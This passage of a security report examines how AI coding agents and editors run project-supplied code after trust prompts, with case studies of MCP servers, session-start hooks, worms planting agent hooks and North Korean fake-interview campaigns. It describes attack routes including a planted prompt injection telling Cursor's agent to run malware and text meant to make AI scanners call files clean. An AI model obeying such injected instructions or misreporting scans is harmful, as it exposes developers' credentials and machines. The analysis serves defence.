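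Build servers also differ from laptops in what they open. A developer usually decides once whether to trust a project and then works on it for months. A build server may check out a colleague's change in one run and a stranger's pull request to the same repository in the next, and a trust decision for the whole repository covers both. The server may also hold credentials for publishing software or changing live systems, which an attacker would value more than most things on a laptop.

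### Claude Code on a build server

Adversa AI tested this case for its 7 May 2026 report on Claude Code. GitHub can run a project's automated jobs on its own servers, and Anthropic supplies an official component, called an action, for running Claude Code in those jobs. The researchers set up a test repository whose project configuration defined an MCP server, and put a dummy secret in the job's environment variables.

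Seconds after the job started, the MCP server sent all the environment variables, including the dummy secret, to an address the researchers controlled, without anyone pressing a key. On a developer's machine, the project also had to approve its own server, but Anthropic's action enables project servers automatically, so defining the server was enough to run it.

The test used a repository the researchers owned, so it shows that the attack works but doesn't measure how many real projects are exposed. What an attacker could steal depends on the credentials each job receives. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis* quotes Alex Polyakov, a co-founder of Adversa AI, who considers developers of widely used tools "a realistic prime target". An attacker who controls the build of such a tool could reach everyone who installs it.

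Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks it designs against, because it treats accepting the trust dialog as consent. Adversa AI replied that a headless run shows no dialog, so under Anthropic's model nobody has consented.

Anthropic has a better defense here than its argument about the dialog, which does not help. In 2025, Anthropic's *How we approach security* already stated that the flag for headless runs disables trust verification, so an operator who uses the flag arguably made the trust decision when they wrote the job. But they made it once, for every change anyone would later propose, and possibly without having read that page. Anthropic's action also makes the choice less visible by setting the options for the operator.

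### Gemini CLI's automatic trust

Google had made the same assumption in Gemini CLI and decided to drop it. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which reproduces Google's advisory of 24 April 2026, says that earlier versions automatically trusted the folder in headless runs and loaded the project's settings and environment variables. Malicious variables could lead to code execution. Google credits researchers at Novee Security and Pillar Security with reporting the issue.

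Novee Security said the project's commands ran on the host machine before Gemini CLI's sandbox started (The Hacker News, 2026). Turning on the sandbox would therefore not have protected an operator from those commands.

The advisory gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. The flaw had no CVE number when the news first appeared, but Corgea's *Gemini CLI* now lists it as CVE-2026-12537. Google fixed it in version 0.39.1 and in a preview of the next release. Headless runs now process a project's configuration only if the operator has explicitly trusted the folder.

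The same update fixed a flaw in how Gemini CLI enforced command restrictions. Operators could list the commands the agent was allowed to run, but in the mode that approves actions automatically, permitting one harmless shell command let the agent run any shell command. A stranger could have exploited this through prompt injection, for example with text in a bug report.

Google warned that jobs relying on automatic trust would stop loading their project settings until operators updated the jobs. It said operators could set a variable that trusts the folder if a job handles only trusted input, such as pull requests from known collaborators. For jobs that handle untrusted input, it advised following its hardening guidance before setting the variable.

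Either way, the operator sets the same variable. The update is an improvement because it makes the trust decision explicit, but Gemini CLI cannot detect whether the operator did the hardening. An operator who sets the variable only to fix a broken job restores the old behavior.

Google's documents are also not fully consistent about what happens without the variable. According to the advisory, the change affects every job that uses Gemini CLI's GitHub action. According to Google's general documentation, a headless run in an untrusted folder stops with an error only if the trust feature is on, and that feature is off by default. The two documents also give the variable slightly different names. An operator should test what a job does in an untrusted folder before relying on either description.

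### What the vendors document now

By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google documented different defaults for headless runs.

| Tool | Default in a headless run | What the operator can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Runs the project's hooks and starts its MCP servers, even in a folder nobody has trusted | Bare mode, which loads neither |
| Codex | Works in a read-only sandbox and loads project hooks only if the project is trusted | A sandbox with more access, or a run that skips the user's settings or the command rules |
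| Gemini CLI | Stops with an error in an untrusted folder if the trust feature is on | A flag or variable that trusts the folder for that session |

Cursor's terminal agent has a flag that marks the folder as trusted, and a reply in a forum thread confirmed that the flag works only in headless runs.

Claude Code is the most permissive of the three tools in the table. In 2025, Anthropic documented only that trust verification was disabled, but it now also specifies that hooks and MCP servers will run. It recommends bare mode for scripts and plans to make it the default for headless runs in a future release. That would reverse the current default of trusting the workspace, without adding a trust prompt.

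In bare mode, Claude Code doesn't look for hooks, MCP servers, plugins or context files from either the project or the user. Anthropic promotes it mainly for faster startup and consistent results across machines, but the security benefit is considerable. Operators have to supply any configuration the job needs. They also need a separate access key, because bare mode doesn't use a subscription login. The agent can still read and edit files and run shell commands, so text in a pull request can influence the model.

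Claude Code can check trust without a dialog. Its background sessions, which a user starts from the terminal and leaves running, check whether the user trusts the folder before doing any work. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, headless runs in a Git worktree were also an exception and still required that someone had accepted the folder. Such checks suit a developer's machine, where the user may have already accepted the folder. A new build server has no saved answers, so the same check would stop every job until the operator supplied one.

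Codex relies most on policy set in advance. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* lists explicit sandbox and approval settings among the reasons to use its headless command. OpenAI advises giving each job the least access it needs and reserving full access for controlled environments, such as an isolated build server. A read-only default limits the damage if the model follows a malicious instruction, but it doesn't determine whose configuration the tool should load, so the separate rule about project trust matters.

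Since version 2.1.259, Claude Code has had a comparable policy that lets an operator deny any request that would otherwise prompt someone for permission. But the policy covers only the model's tool requests during the session. A hook or MCP server from the project starts without such a request, so an operator could deny every prompt and still run a stranger's code at startup.

### Reviewed branches and limited credentials

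Adversa AI advises against running Claude Code headlessly on servers that handle untrusted pull requests. It says teams that need headless runs should limit them to branches with reviewed changes, such as the main branch after a merge. It also recommends that the servers have no access to production credentials, including cloud accounts and signing and deployment keys. SecurityWeek repeated the advice about reviewed branches.

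The rule restores the missing trust decision by having a person review the change before the agent runs. It works only if reviewers read the project configuration as carefully as the code, and Check Point had argued that they often don't. Adversa AI therefore also recommends an automatic check that fails when a pull request adds or changes an MCP configuration file, so that a person must review the file before any job uses it.

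Running the agent only after the merge also prevents it from reviewing pull requests before a person does. Many operators would want an agent on a build server for that job, which Google's advisory gives as an example of a risky one. A team that wants such reviews could run the agent in bare mode, or with another setting that ignores project configuration, on a server that holds almost no credentials.

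The operator can't remove every credential from an unattended run, because the agent needs a key to contact the model and a job on GitHub usually has a repository token too. The operator can limit what each credential permits and keep deployment on a separate server. These precautions protect the team even when a reviewer misses a malicious setting or the tool has another startup flaw.

Adversa AI recommends replacing any credentials the agent's environment could reach during past runs on outside projects. The project's code runs before the model does anything, so a clean session log doesn't rule out an attack.

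## Attacks on developers through project files, 2025–2026

Researchers found most of the coding agent flaws described so far through harmless tests. The documented attacks on developers mostly used features that worked as designed, such as editor tasks, hooks and install scripts.

### Job exercises with an editor task

Contagious Interview is a campaign of fake job interviews that researchers attribute to North Korea. Microsoft's *Contagious Interview malware delivered through fake developer job interviews* (2026) dates the campaign to December 2022 or earlier. Recent targets included developers at media, communications and business software companies. The attackers pose as recruiters for cryptocurrency traders or AI companies. They hold technical discussions and follow up, so a request to download a coding exercise seems routine.

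The exercise originally infected people when they installed and ran an npm package. By late 2025 the attackers had added a second route, a VS Code task set to start when someone opens the folder. *Threat Actors Expand Abuse of Microsoft Visual Studio Code* (Xhaflaire, 2026) describes a case that Jamf, a security firm for Apple devices, found in January. The developer clones the repository and opens it in VS Code, which asks whether they trust its author. If they accept, VS Code runs the task, which downloads a backdoor, a program that lets the attacker control the machine remotely.

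On macOS the task ran in the background with its output hidden, and it kept running even if the user closed VS Code. The backdoor contacted the attackers' server every five seconds. On one machine that Jamf was monitoring, further instructions arrived about eight minutes after infection.

Xhaflaire advises developers to review a repository before trusting it. A careful reviewer could have found the task, but not the backdoor, because the task fetched the backdoor from a web address. The attackers changed that address several times before GitHub removed the repository. According to OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks such campaigns, in other versions they kept the malicious code in the project but disguised it, for example as a font file.

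VS Code followed the correct order in these cases, showing the trust prompt first and running the task only after the developer accepted. Declining would have blocked the task, but the supposed employer had asked for working code, which is hard to write in restricted mode.

### How many people the campaign harmed

Microsoft does not say how many victims there were. The best figures come from *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026). Hutchins investigated one North Korean group for the security firm Expel. The group uses the same malware as Contagious Interview and mainly targets blockchain developers. A configuration mistake exposed a database that the attackers apparently used to track their staff's results.

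The database listed 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets from 2,726 developers' infected systems. Wallets added in the first three months of 2026 held up to $12 million.

That sum is the value of the wallets the attackers had recorded, not the amount they stole. The database contained no private keys, which an attacker needs to move the money, and hardware devices protected many of the wallets. Hutchins could confirm only that funds from at least 13 wallets had reached a known North Korean address. That address had received more than $1.1 million, but some of it may have come from other campaigns.

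The figures also don't show how many infections began with an editor task. The group put a second backdoor in the exercise's code, and it ran when the developer ran the exercise. Hutchins explains that this caught people who used another editor, had turned off tasks or had opened the project in restricted mode. Declining the trust prompt therefore protected developers only until they ran the exercise.

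In March 2026 Trend Micro found more than 750 infected repositories and over 500 malicious VS Code task configurations in a related North Korean campaign. Some of the repositories belonged to established organizations, such as the database company DataStax, so job applicants were not the only people at risk. These counts show how widely the attackers spread the files but not how many people were infected, since a single repository may have infected nobody or many people.

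### The VS Code team's reply

Jamf's report drew 301 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. According to Visual Studio Magazine, Daniel Imms, a member of the VS Code team, argued in reply to critics there that Workspace Trust was the protection against this attack and that the victims had clicked through it. A user who was unsure could decline to trust the project and browse it in restricted mode, which disables debugging and some language features.

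The critics mostly objected to how the prompt explained the choice. One had used VS Code for years without knowing exactly what restricted mode was. Another thought the warning that VS Code "may automatically execute files" read like boilerplate. In most programs, opening a folder only displays its contents, so a user could accept the prompt without expecting anything to run.

Imms defended the word "may" because VS Code can't predict what a user's extensions will do with a project. The team had considered a more detailed warning but decided it would be too much to read. A researcher then suggested a specific warning for projects that contain tasks, especially tasks configured to hide their output. This wouldn't require prediction, since VS Code can tell whether a project has a task set to start automatically. Imms replied, correctly, that trust enables other things besides tasks, but tasks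 were what attackers were using.

Imms conceded that people often open a folder just to read a log or make a quick edit. He suggested VS Code could open temporary and system folders in restricted mode without asking, but doubted it would ever do so for every folder. In June 2026, Microsoft made restricted mode the default for new folders.

A narrower change came sooner, when Visual Studio Code's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026), released on 4 February, turned automatic tasks off by default. Trusting a folder no longer starts them unless the user has changed a setting. Microsoft's March report still describes tasks that run once the user grants trust, which fits older versions and users who had turned automatic tasks back on.

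The new default would have blocked the task in Jamf's case even after the developer accepted the prompt. Imms had warned that trusting a malicious folder would be dangerous even if tasks did not run automatically, and the second backdoor Hutchins described supports that warning.

### npm packages with a hook for Claude Code

In May 2026 attackers published npm packages that contained a session-start hook for Claude Code. OSV's *MAL-2026-3648* (2026) covers one of them, auth-javascript, whose name imitates a real login library, and mentions two others from the same account. Singh's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* reports five packages from two accounts, all published within an hour and carrying the same malicious program. Singh works for SafeDep, the security firm that discovered the packages.

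An install script ran the program as soon as a developer installed the package, and the hook was meant to run it again whenever Claude Code opened the project. The program collected environment variables and files from the home directory and sent them to the attackers. The packages were convincing copies of real libraries. Some included the real library's code, and at least two had version numbers in line with the genuine releases.

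The install script alone makes this a serious attack, but the evidence that the hook worked is weaker. OSV and Singh write that the hook runs every time Claude Code opens the affected project, and Datadog Security Labs repeats this, but neither OSV nor Singh describes a test. npm puts each package in its own subfolder of the project, and the hook's settings file was there. Claude Code reads the settings of the project it opens, so the hook would probably not have run in ordinary use unless someone copied the file into the main project or started Claude Code in the package's folder. Singh mentions in the cleanup advice that a copied file would survive the package's removal.

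The first infection involved no trust prompt, because npm at the time ran install scripts without asking. Developers who had never used Claude Code were equally exposed. npm's July change would normally have blocked the script. The hook, if it ran at all, would normally have run only in a folder the user had trusted.

Neither OSV nor Singh reports the number of victims. In June, Google's security team linked auth-javascript to IronWorm, a larger campaign whose malware also steals cryptocurrency wallets and spreads by using the victim's GitHub and npm credentials. SC Media's *IronWorm malware, similar to Shai-Hulud, hits 57 projects across 9 organizations* indicates the scale of that campaign, but most of the 57 projects were unrelated to the five packages.

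### Worms that planted files in their victims' repositories

Shai-Hulud is a series of npm worms that began in 2025. They spread much as CERT had warned in 2016, by using a developer's stolen credentials to publish infected versions of that developer's packages. In April 2026 a new wave, Mini Shai-Hulud, spread through four packages used with SAP's business software. The Hacker News' *SAP-Related npm Packages Compromised* (2026) reported that the worm also added a Claude Code hook and a VS Code task to every GitHub repository it could reach. The outlet lists this as a difference from earlier waves, so the 2025 worms probably didn't plant such files.

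Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes both the worm's agent hook and its editor task, and SafeDep's *Mini Shai Hulud and SAP Compromise* confirms the task. OpenSourceMalware's *Mini Shai-Hulud Weaponizes Tasks.JSON Files* found that the worm could write to up to fifty branches, or parallel versions, of each repository. It argues that the worm's makers copied the editor task from the North Korean campaigns and added the agent hook themselves.

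In June a related worm, which researchers call Miasma or Hades, planted files that targeted more tools. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) describes a single commit that added a malicious program and five files to launch it. Two of the files contained session-start hooks, one for Claude Code and one for Gemini CLI. A third contained a VS Code task, a fourth added the program to the project's test command, and the fifth was a prompt injection telling Cursor's agent to run the program.

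Florescu, a Romanian developer who maintains a popular component for displaying tables, published a first-hand account of how the worm altered five of his repositories within 49 seconds. The worm also reached 73 Microsoft repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* found the same fingerprint in more than 120 repositories.

The cleanup was slow for people without a security team. On 11 June, eight days after the attack, SafeDep's follow-up scan, *Miasma Worm*, still found the malicious program in 123 repositories across 56 accounts. Florescu could not fix his own repositories at first because GitHub had locked him out of his account.

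The commits themselves, a victim's account and analyses by several firms show that the worms planted these files. The number of people the files infected is much less clear. Fogel's team found roughly 88 encrypted sets of stolen credentials in two compromised accounts, but that count doesn't separate people who opened an infected repository from those who installed an infected package. Some planted files were also unlikely to run. In one Microsoft repository, the attacker hid the commit on a dormant branch, which developers who clone the project don't normally open.

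### How much the right order would have prevented

VS Code, Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini CLI have different defaults, so opening an infected repository is less dangerous in some of them than SafeDep reported. SafeDep wrote that anyone who opened one in any of these tools would run the malware "with no further interaction".

| Where the developer opens the repository | File planted by the June worm | What stands in the way by default |
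|---|---|---|
| VS Code | Editor task | A trust decision, and since version 1.109 automatic tasks are off even in trusted folders |
| Claude Code at a terminal | Session-start hook | A trust prompt the first time, but nothing if the user already trusts the repository |
| Gemini CLI at a terminal | Session-start hook | Nothing, unless the user has turned on the trust feature |
| Cursor's editor | Instructions for the agent | No trust prompt, but the model has to follow the instructions |
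| Claude Code on a build server | Session-start hook | Nothing, unless the operator uses bare mode |

Cursor's default settings would also let the planted VS Code task run without prompting the user, unless Anysphere has adopted VS Code's newer default for tasks.

A prompt before running project code would have helped most where the tool showed none, as with Gemini CLI's default settings. It would have added nothing to the VS Code route in Contagious Interview, because VS Code already showed a prompt and the victims accepted it. None of the attacks described here relied on any of the ordering flaws that researchers had found in VS Code or Claude Code. Attackers had little reason to look for such flaws while so many people accepted the prompt.

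Fogel argues that the remaining gap is "human, not technical", because developers trust their employer's repositories by reflex. This is a little unfair to developers in the case of the worms. A developer who tells VS Code that they trust a colleague is answering honestly, but that answer offers no protection when the worm commits files with the colleague's stolen credentials. A developer who trusted the repository months earlier may not be asked again. VS Code now requires a second decision before running automatic tasks, which addresses this better than an earlier prompt would because it applies even when the contributors are trustworthy.

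### Signs of an attack

OpenSourceMalware advises teams to search every repository for tasks that start when a folder opens and for session-start hooks that nobody on the team wrote, rather than for signs of a particular campaign. This also finds later attacks that use the same technique, whereas a list of known malicious files soon goes out of date. The site also advises teams to allow only hooks and tasks they have approved.

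OpenSourceMalware's advice includes "workspace trust off by default in VS Code", presumably meaning that new folders should start untrusted. Taken literally, this could do harm, because turning off the Workspace Trust feature makes VS Code treat every folder as trusted.

The author's name on a commit is weak evidence of who made it, because anyone can enter someone else's name. The June worm's commits appeared under the names of GitHub's automation service, the Claude agent and a real Microsoft contributor. Fogel recommends alerts for unsigned commits under such names.

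Microsoft lists warning signs of a fake interview that a developer can check before opening anything: a newly created account or repository, an unusually complicated setup, shortened links to download sites, and instructions to disable security software or trust an unknown author. It also advises doing interview exercises in a disposable virtual machine with no access to work accounts. Unlike restricted mode, the virtual machine limits the damage even when the developer runs the exercise.

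Microsoft suggests checking a possibly infected machine for an editor that starts a shell, which then downloads and runs a script. Other signs are JavaScript or Python programs that search the disk for passwords, read the clipboard or take screenshots. Hutchins found that even leading security products did not immediately detect the malware on work machines, probably because such programs are common on developers' computers.

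Datadog Security Labs recommends watching for coding agents that start programs from inside the project folder, especially before the first user prompt. Ordinary Git queries and MCP servers can look similar, so it advises checking the program's location and start time together. It also warns that a search of the settings files can find nothing even when the project is malicious.

Asking an AI model to inspect the project can help. Hutchins reports that leading models often found the backdoors in fake exercises easily, and that several targets then exposed the attackers publicly. The attackers responded by testing their exercises on AI models first. The June worm's program opened with text designed to make an AI scanner report the file as clean or refuse to read it. A warning from a model is therefore worth acting on, but a project may still be malicious even if the model finds nothing.

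Canceling stolen credentials, the usual first response, could make things worse with the June worm. Fogel reports that the malware checked whether the stolen GitHub token still worked and could delete the user's home directory if it didn't. He advises disconnecting the machine from the network, removing the malware's background programs and only then canceling the token.

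## The 2026 dispute over what accepting the prompt permits

Even when a tool waits for the user's answer, a user who accepts the prompt may not expect what happens next. The developers tricked by fake job interviews had accepted VS Code's prompt, and critics argued that its wording had not prepared them for what followed. The same argument began over coding agents in May 2026, when Adversa AI published TrustFall, its study of what happens after a user trusts a folder. Adversa reported that Anthropic had already declined to treat the result as a vulnerability.

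### One keypress in four tools

Rony Utevsky, who led the study, built a test project whose configuration both defined and approved a local MCP server. The server only opened the calculator. A user who started Claude Code in the project's folder just had to press Enter at the trust prompt for the server to start with the user's full privileges. It started before the model had called any tool, and nothing on the screen showed that it was running.

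Adversa AI first tested Claude Code version 2.1.129 and, after Anthropic replied, ran the same test on Gemini CLI, Copilot CLI and Cursor CLI. All three also started the project's server as soon as the user accepted the prompt, but their prompts gave different amounts of information.

| Tool | Does the prompt mention MCP? | Does it list the project's servers? | Does it default to yes? |
|---|---|---|---|
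| Claude Code | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Gemini CLI has the most informative prompt, but users see it only if they have turned on the trust feature, which is off by default. Adversa AI's comparison doesn't mention this. It also gives a version number only for Claude Code, so its entries for the other three tools describe the prompts as they were around the start of May.

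A list of server names helps only a little, because the project's author chooses the names and an attacker would pick an ordinary one, such as "linter". Showing the whole command would help more, if the user can see all of it. In a later finding called DeepJack, Adversa AI reported that a command in Cursor's dialog for installing MCP servers could scroll out of view before the user approved it.

Adversa AI concluded that the four tools shared a convention, and argued that researchers can't privately report a convention to a vendor the way they can a vulnerability. Its report therefore includes Anthropic's answer but none from Google, GitHub or Cursor's maker. SecurityWeek described Claude Code finding and downloading the malicious repository by itself, but in Adversa AI's account a person clones the project and opens it.

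### The wording before and after version 2.1

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's trust dialog warned that the project's MCP configuration could execute code. Users could trust everything, trust the folder with MCP servers turned off, or refuse.

Since version 2.1, the dialog has included the question "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and the statement that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". It doesn't mention MCP, and users can no longer trust the folder without also trusting its MCP servers.

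Losing that choice matters more than the shorter text. A developer with a take-home exercise may want the agent to read and edit the code without starting helper programs that the exercise's author picked. The old dialog offered that option. Now the developer has to accept both or neither, unless they already know which settings stop the helper programs from starting.

Adversa AI calls the change a regression and claims in one heading that the dialog no longer mentions code execution. That claim is overstated, because the dialog text Adversa quotes includes the word "execute".

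### Anthropic's answer and Adversa's reply

According to Adversa AI, Anthropic's security team holds that a user who accepts the trust dialog has agreed to all of the project's configuration, including the MCP servers and the settings that approve them. The flaw Check Point found in 2025 bypassed the dialog because the servers started before the user answered. In TrustFall, the servers start after the user accepts, so in Anthropic's view the dialog worked as designed.

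This account of Anthropic's reasoning comes from its critic. Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when Help Net Security published *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*. But the account matches Anthropic's documentation, under which a project's approval of its own servers takes effect once the user trusts the folder.

Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary at the trust dialog, but objects that the dialog doesn't tell users what accepting it permits. It argues that most people would take trusting a folder to mean trusting the code inside, and would not expect programs to start immediately that can reach their access keys, command history and every other project on the machine.

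It adds that Claude Code treated comparable settings unevenly. Claude Code showed the red warning when a project's settings requested the mode that skips permission prompts, but showed no second warning when they approved the project's own MCP servers.

### Whether users know what they are accepting

Anthropic's argument has practical merit because a project that the user trusts will usually get to run code soon anyway, for instance when the agent runs its tests. A single boundary is also easier to explain and enforce. Asking separately about every feature that can run code would bring back the scattered prompts that Microsoft abandoned in 2021, and users would soon click through those too.

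But acceptance is only meaningful if the user understood the question. Anthropic conceded this in 2025, when it treated its dialog's vague wording as a vulnerability to fix, even though the project's code ran only after the user had accepted, as in TrustFall. At the time, the dialog asked, "Do you trust the files in this folder?", according to Vulners' *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning*.

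The current dialog is better than the 2025 one because it mentions execution without suggesting that Claude Code will ask again, but it doesn't make clear when execution happens or what starts it. It describes what Claude Code will be able to do, and users know that Claude Code's actions are normally checked. In manual mode, according to Anthropic, the user approves commands. In the default mode, a separate AI model reviews actions instead. Neither check applies when an MCP server starts, because the model hasn't initiated any action. Check Point's researchers, who examine such tools professionally, had also expected a second prompt before a hook ran.

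Adversa AI also objects to the word "here", since an MCP server can read files far outside the folder. Any program a developer runs can do the same, including the project's tests, so an experienced user might not find this surprising. But the folder is a boundary for Claude Code's own file tools, which in manual mode need the user's approval to read or write outside it. This gives users some reason to think that trusting a folder doesn't allow access to files elsewhere.

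Neither company has published evidence of how users read the dialog. Adversa AI writes that developers click through such prompts dozens of times a week, and SecurityWeek compares the dialog to browser warnings that almost everyone dismisses, but both do so without giving measurements. A researcher could show developers both versions of the dialog and ask what they expect to start when they accept. Until someone does, Adversa AI's view that users are not making an informed decision is plausible, especially given what Check Point's researchers expected, but its claim that this is "not a close question" is stronger than its evidence.

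### Why one setting gets a red warning and another does not

Adversa AI argues that Anthropic put the stronger warning on the less dangerous setting. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the model still has to take a harmful action, whereas a malicious MCP server runs its code every time it starts. Both can act with the user's full privileges, so the main difference is how certain the harm is, and Adversa AI is right that it is more certain with a malicious server.

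Anthropic replied that the two settings act on different parts of the program. It said the extra warning adds a layer of protection to one part, and the lack of a warning elsewhere doesn't mean a boundary is missing. This argument has some merit, because the permission mode affects everything the model does for the rest of the session, including after it has read a malicious web page. A user who trusts a project's developers hasn't agreed to trust whoever wrote that page, so it is reasonable to ask about the permission mode separately.

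Anthropic's position is harder to reconcile with Claude Code's separate prompt for MCP servers, which Anthropic says asks for approval before using a project's servers "for security reasons". The prompt is unnecessary if trusting the folder already covers the servers, but if it protects the user, the project should not be able to approve its own servers.

Acceptance also does not cover quite all of the project configuration. Claude Code never takes certain settings from a project, including the stored options for plugins, which are add-on packages. It inserts these options into the commands for hooks and servers, and Anthropic writes that "a cloned repository must not be able to supply them". However, the same repository can define its own server and approve it.

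Adversa AI's proposals also have gaps. It wants Claude Code to ignore server approvals and rules that allow tools when they come from any file inside the project, show a separate MCP dialog that defaults to refusal, and ask once about each new server. These changes would have stopped TrustFall, but a malicious project could still have run code after the user accepted, because a session-start hook can run the same program without an MCP server. Adversa AI's list of three routes that a defender has to check omits hooks.

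A team may have a legitimate reason to commit these approvals, such as wanting everyone to get the same servers without a prompt. Anthropic lets projects share settings for this reason. Adversa AI suggests that such teams opt in through each user's own settings instead. That keeps the decision out of the repository, but a user who approves all project servers in their general settings approves them for every project they open, including a stranger's. An approval limited to one project, stored where the project can't write it, would suit these teams better.

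### Project code that ran without a hook

On 3 August 2026, Datadog Security Labs reported similar results by different routes. Codex asks users to review a project's hooks separately, so Datadog looked for another way a trusted project could run code before the user typed anything.

In Codex, a project could run code by defining a local MCP server. Codex started the server as soon as the user trusted the project, without the review it required for hooks, even if the model never called the server.

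In the Claude Code test, the project's settings changed an environment variable so that when Claude Code queried Git during startup, it ran a file from the project instead of the real Git. The test used no hook or MCP server. The file ran before the model had responded to anything and without anyone approving a shell command.

Datadog Security Labs' diagram of the two sequences, *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review*, lists the versions tested as Codex 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185, both on a Mac. The tests show that the routes existed, but not how many real projects use them. Both tests began after the user had accepted the trust prompt, so neither demonstrates pre-trust execution.

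Together with TrustFall, the tests show that Codex and Claude Code each ask their second question about a different feature.

| Tool | Separate question about a project's hooks | Separate question about a project's MCP servers |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Yes | No |
| Claude Code | No | Yes, unless the project has approved its own servers |

In either tool, an attacker can use the feature that runs without a second question. Asking a second question about one feature can also mislead users about the others. A developer who has reviewed Codex's hooks may believe they have checked everything that starts automatically, even though the same program could be in the MCP configuration.

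The same problem affects people who inspect a project by hand. Hooks have received so much attention that a reviewer may look for them, find none and stop. Datadog Security Labs lists other places to look, including skills (reusable instructions for the agent, which can contain commands), editor tasks, development container settings, environment variables and ordinary executable files. A reviewer has to check all of them because an attacker can use any one.

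Blocking environment variables known to be dangerous would not solve this, because the list will always be incomplete. Git's developers concluded the same about Git's own settings. Some variables take effect only when a shell or a particular language's runtime starts, and any program can treat a variable as an instruction to run something. A tool could instead accept only variables known to be harmless, or ignore the project's variables when it starts programs for its own purposes.

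Datadog advises people to treat trusting a project like running its setup script. It recommends that anyone who would not let the project run code on their machine open it in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. This advice is sound and consistent with Anthropic's position on what acceptance permits. It also supports Adversa AI's complaint, because neither the question nor the explanation in Claude Code's dialog would lead most people to think of a setup script.

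### What vendors have changed since

Anthropic has tightened some of its rules since TrustFall but has kept the one in dispute.

One change affects the private settings file that a user can keep inside a project. Adversa AI had warned that a malicious repository could include this file, which takes precedence over the shared settings file. According to Anthropic, Claude Code used to apply the file's server approvals even in a folder the user had never trusted, as long as Git wasn't tracking the file. Since version 2.1.207, Claude Code has waited for the trust decision before applying them, except in the user's own configuration folders.

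Since version 2.1.257, a trusted project can no longer select the mode that skips permission prompts, but it can still approve its own servers. The change sharpened the contrast Adversa AI complained about.

Anthropic has also limited what a project's remote MCP servers can receive. A project's configuration can insert environment variables into the address or headers of a request to a remote server. Claude Code now leaves the user's Anthropic and cloud credentials blank in these requests, so a project can't use this feature to send them to a server it names. This doesn't protect against a local server, which can read credential files directly.

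Anthropic's current security page doesn't quote the trust dialog, so it leaves open whether the wording has changed since May.

OpenAI released a related change four days after Datadog's post. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, reports that the new version blocks the use of credentials in repositories the user has not trusted. This protects people who decline the trust prompt or have not answered it yet, but it doesn't affect Datadog's test, because the user in that test had trusted the project.

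Google states its position more plainly than Anthropic does, writing that trusting a folder "unlocks the full functionality" of Gemini CLI. The choice is all-or-nothing, as it is with Anthropic, but Gemini CLI's prompt does list the servers that will start.

In February, Microsoft separated VS Code's automatic tasks from the trust decision. None of the changes to Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI described here does the same for MCP servers.

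### Trusting the folder but not its servers

Claude Code users can still get something close to the answer that version 2.1 removed, but they have to set it up before they start. Anthropic documents a startup option that loads only the MCP servers named on the command line and skips the project's. Hooks still run under this option. Another option excludes the project's settings, which should also keep out the hooks and environment variables defined there.

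For companies, Adversa AI recommends settings that let an administrator turn off project MCP approvals and list the servers staff may use. Anthropic's documentation describes a broader restriction that blocks both hooks and MCP servers from projects but still allows those in plugins the company has chosen. The broader restriction is the better choice because turning off only the MCP approvals would leave project hooks unblocked. Neither restriction covers the environment variables in Datadog's test.

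Few organizations seem to use these controls. Alex Polyakov of Adversa AI told Help Net Security that the firm had not often seen such secure settings and had instead seen the opposite. This is one security firm's impression, not a survey, but it fits how the controls work. To use any of them, someone must know before seeing the trust dialog that trusting a folder can start programs, because the dialog doesn't explain this.

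## Approval that outlasts the files it was given for, 2025–2026

Even a user who knows exactly what the trust prompt permits can judge only the files in the project at the time. Those files keep changing in a shared repository, but several coding agents keep applying the original approval.

Suppose a developer opens a company repository in January. The project configuration defines one local MCP server, which searches the company's internal documentation. The developer reads the definition, sees nothing wrong and trusts the folder. In March, a commit from a colleague's account keeps the server's name but changes the command that starts it. The developer pulls the latest changes and opens the agent. Because the folder is already on its list of trusted folders, the agent runs the new command without asking.

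The startup order was correct, since the trust decision came before any project code ran, but the decision also came two months before the new command existed. The colleague may not know about the commit, because an attacker with a stolen access token can make one in the colleague's name. The developer sees no new prompt and would have to inspect the configuration after every download to notice the change.

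### Cursor's approval by name

Cursor shipped with Workspace Trust off, but it asked users before first starting a project's MCP server. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor stored the answer under the server's name and did not check whether the command or its arguments had changed since the user approved them.

Researchers at Check Point called the flaw MCPoison. They put a harmless server in a shared project, approved it as a victim would, and then replaced its command. Cursor ran the new command without a prompt when the victim synchronized the repository and each time the victim opened the project. A single approval could therefore give an attacker lasting access to the victim's machine.

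GCVE (2025) lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected. The attacker needed permission to change the branch the victim was working on, or access to files on the victim's machine. This probably explains why the flaw has a severity score of 7.2, while several Claude Code flaws that required only a stranger's repository received 8.8. According to Tenable, nobody exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

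Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor 1.3 fixed it 13 days later. Cursor now asks the user to approve any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, before the changed server can start. The release notes did not mention the flaw, so Charikov and colleagues confirmed the fix with their own tests. Cursor's maker did publish an advisory, and The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) quotes its description of an attacker "modifying an already trusted MCP configuration file".

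A name is a weak basis for approval because anyone who edits the project can reuse it. Claude Code's worktree flaw similarly allowed a new folder to pass for a trusted one.

### Three reports that the vendors closed

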